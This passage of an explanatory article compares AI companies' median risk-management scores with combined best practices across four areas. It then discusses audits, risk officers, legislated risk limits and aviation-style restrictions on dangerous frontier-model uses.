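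| Area | Median score | Best practices combined | Share of the shortfall that copying would close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 69% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% | 42% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% | 37% |
| Measuring and judging risk | 17% | 39% | 27% |

In governance, copying existing practices would add 55 of the 80 points that a typical company is missing. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies mainly need to adopt such practices, because banks, airlines and nuclear plants already know how to run an audit or appoint a risk officer. But they suspect that some of the methods needed to measure risk don't exist yet.

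Funding and legislation could therefore provide internal auditors, outside evaluators who are free to publish, and a risk officer whose pay doesn't depend on the release date. Legislation could also set a limit on risk. A government doesn't need a scientific discovery to decide that a 1 in 10,000 chance of some disaster is too high, because that is a choice about what people should have to accept.

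Showing that a model meets the limit is difficult because nobody can yet convert a test score into a reliable estimate of the chance of harm. Investigators of the Comet crashes knew what to look for once they suspected metal fatigue, but AI researchers don't yet have an agreed theory for deciding what to measure.

Aviation regulators don't understand large neural networks any better than AI companies do, so EASA is keeping learned software out of an aircraft's most critical functions for now. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to the most dangerous uses of frontier models and relax it as evidence arrives. AI companies would then lose sales because their models aren't well enough understood, which would give them a strong reason to fund the missing research.
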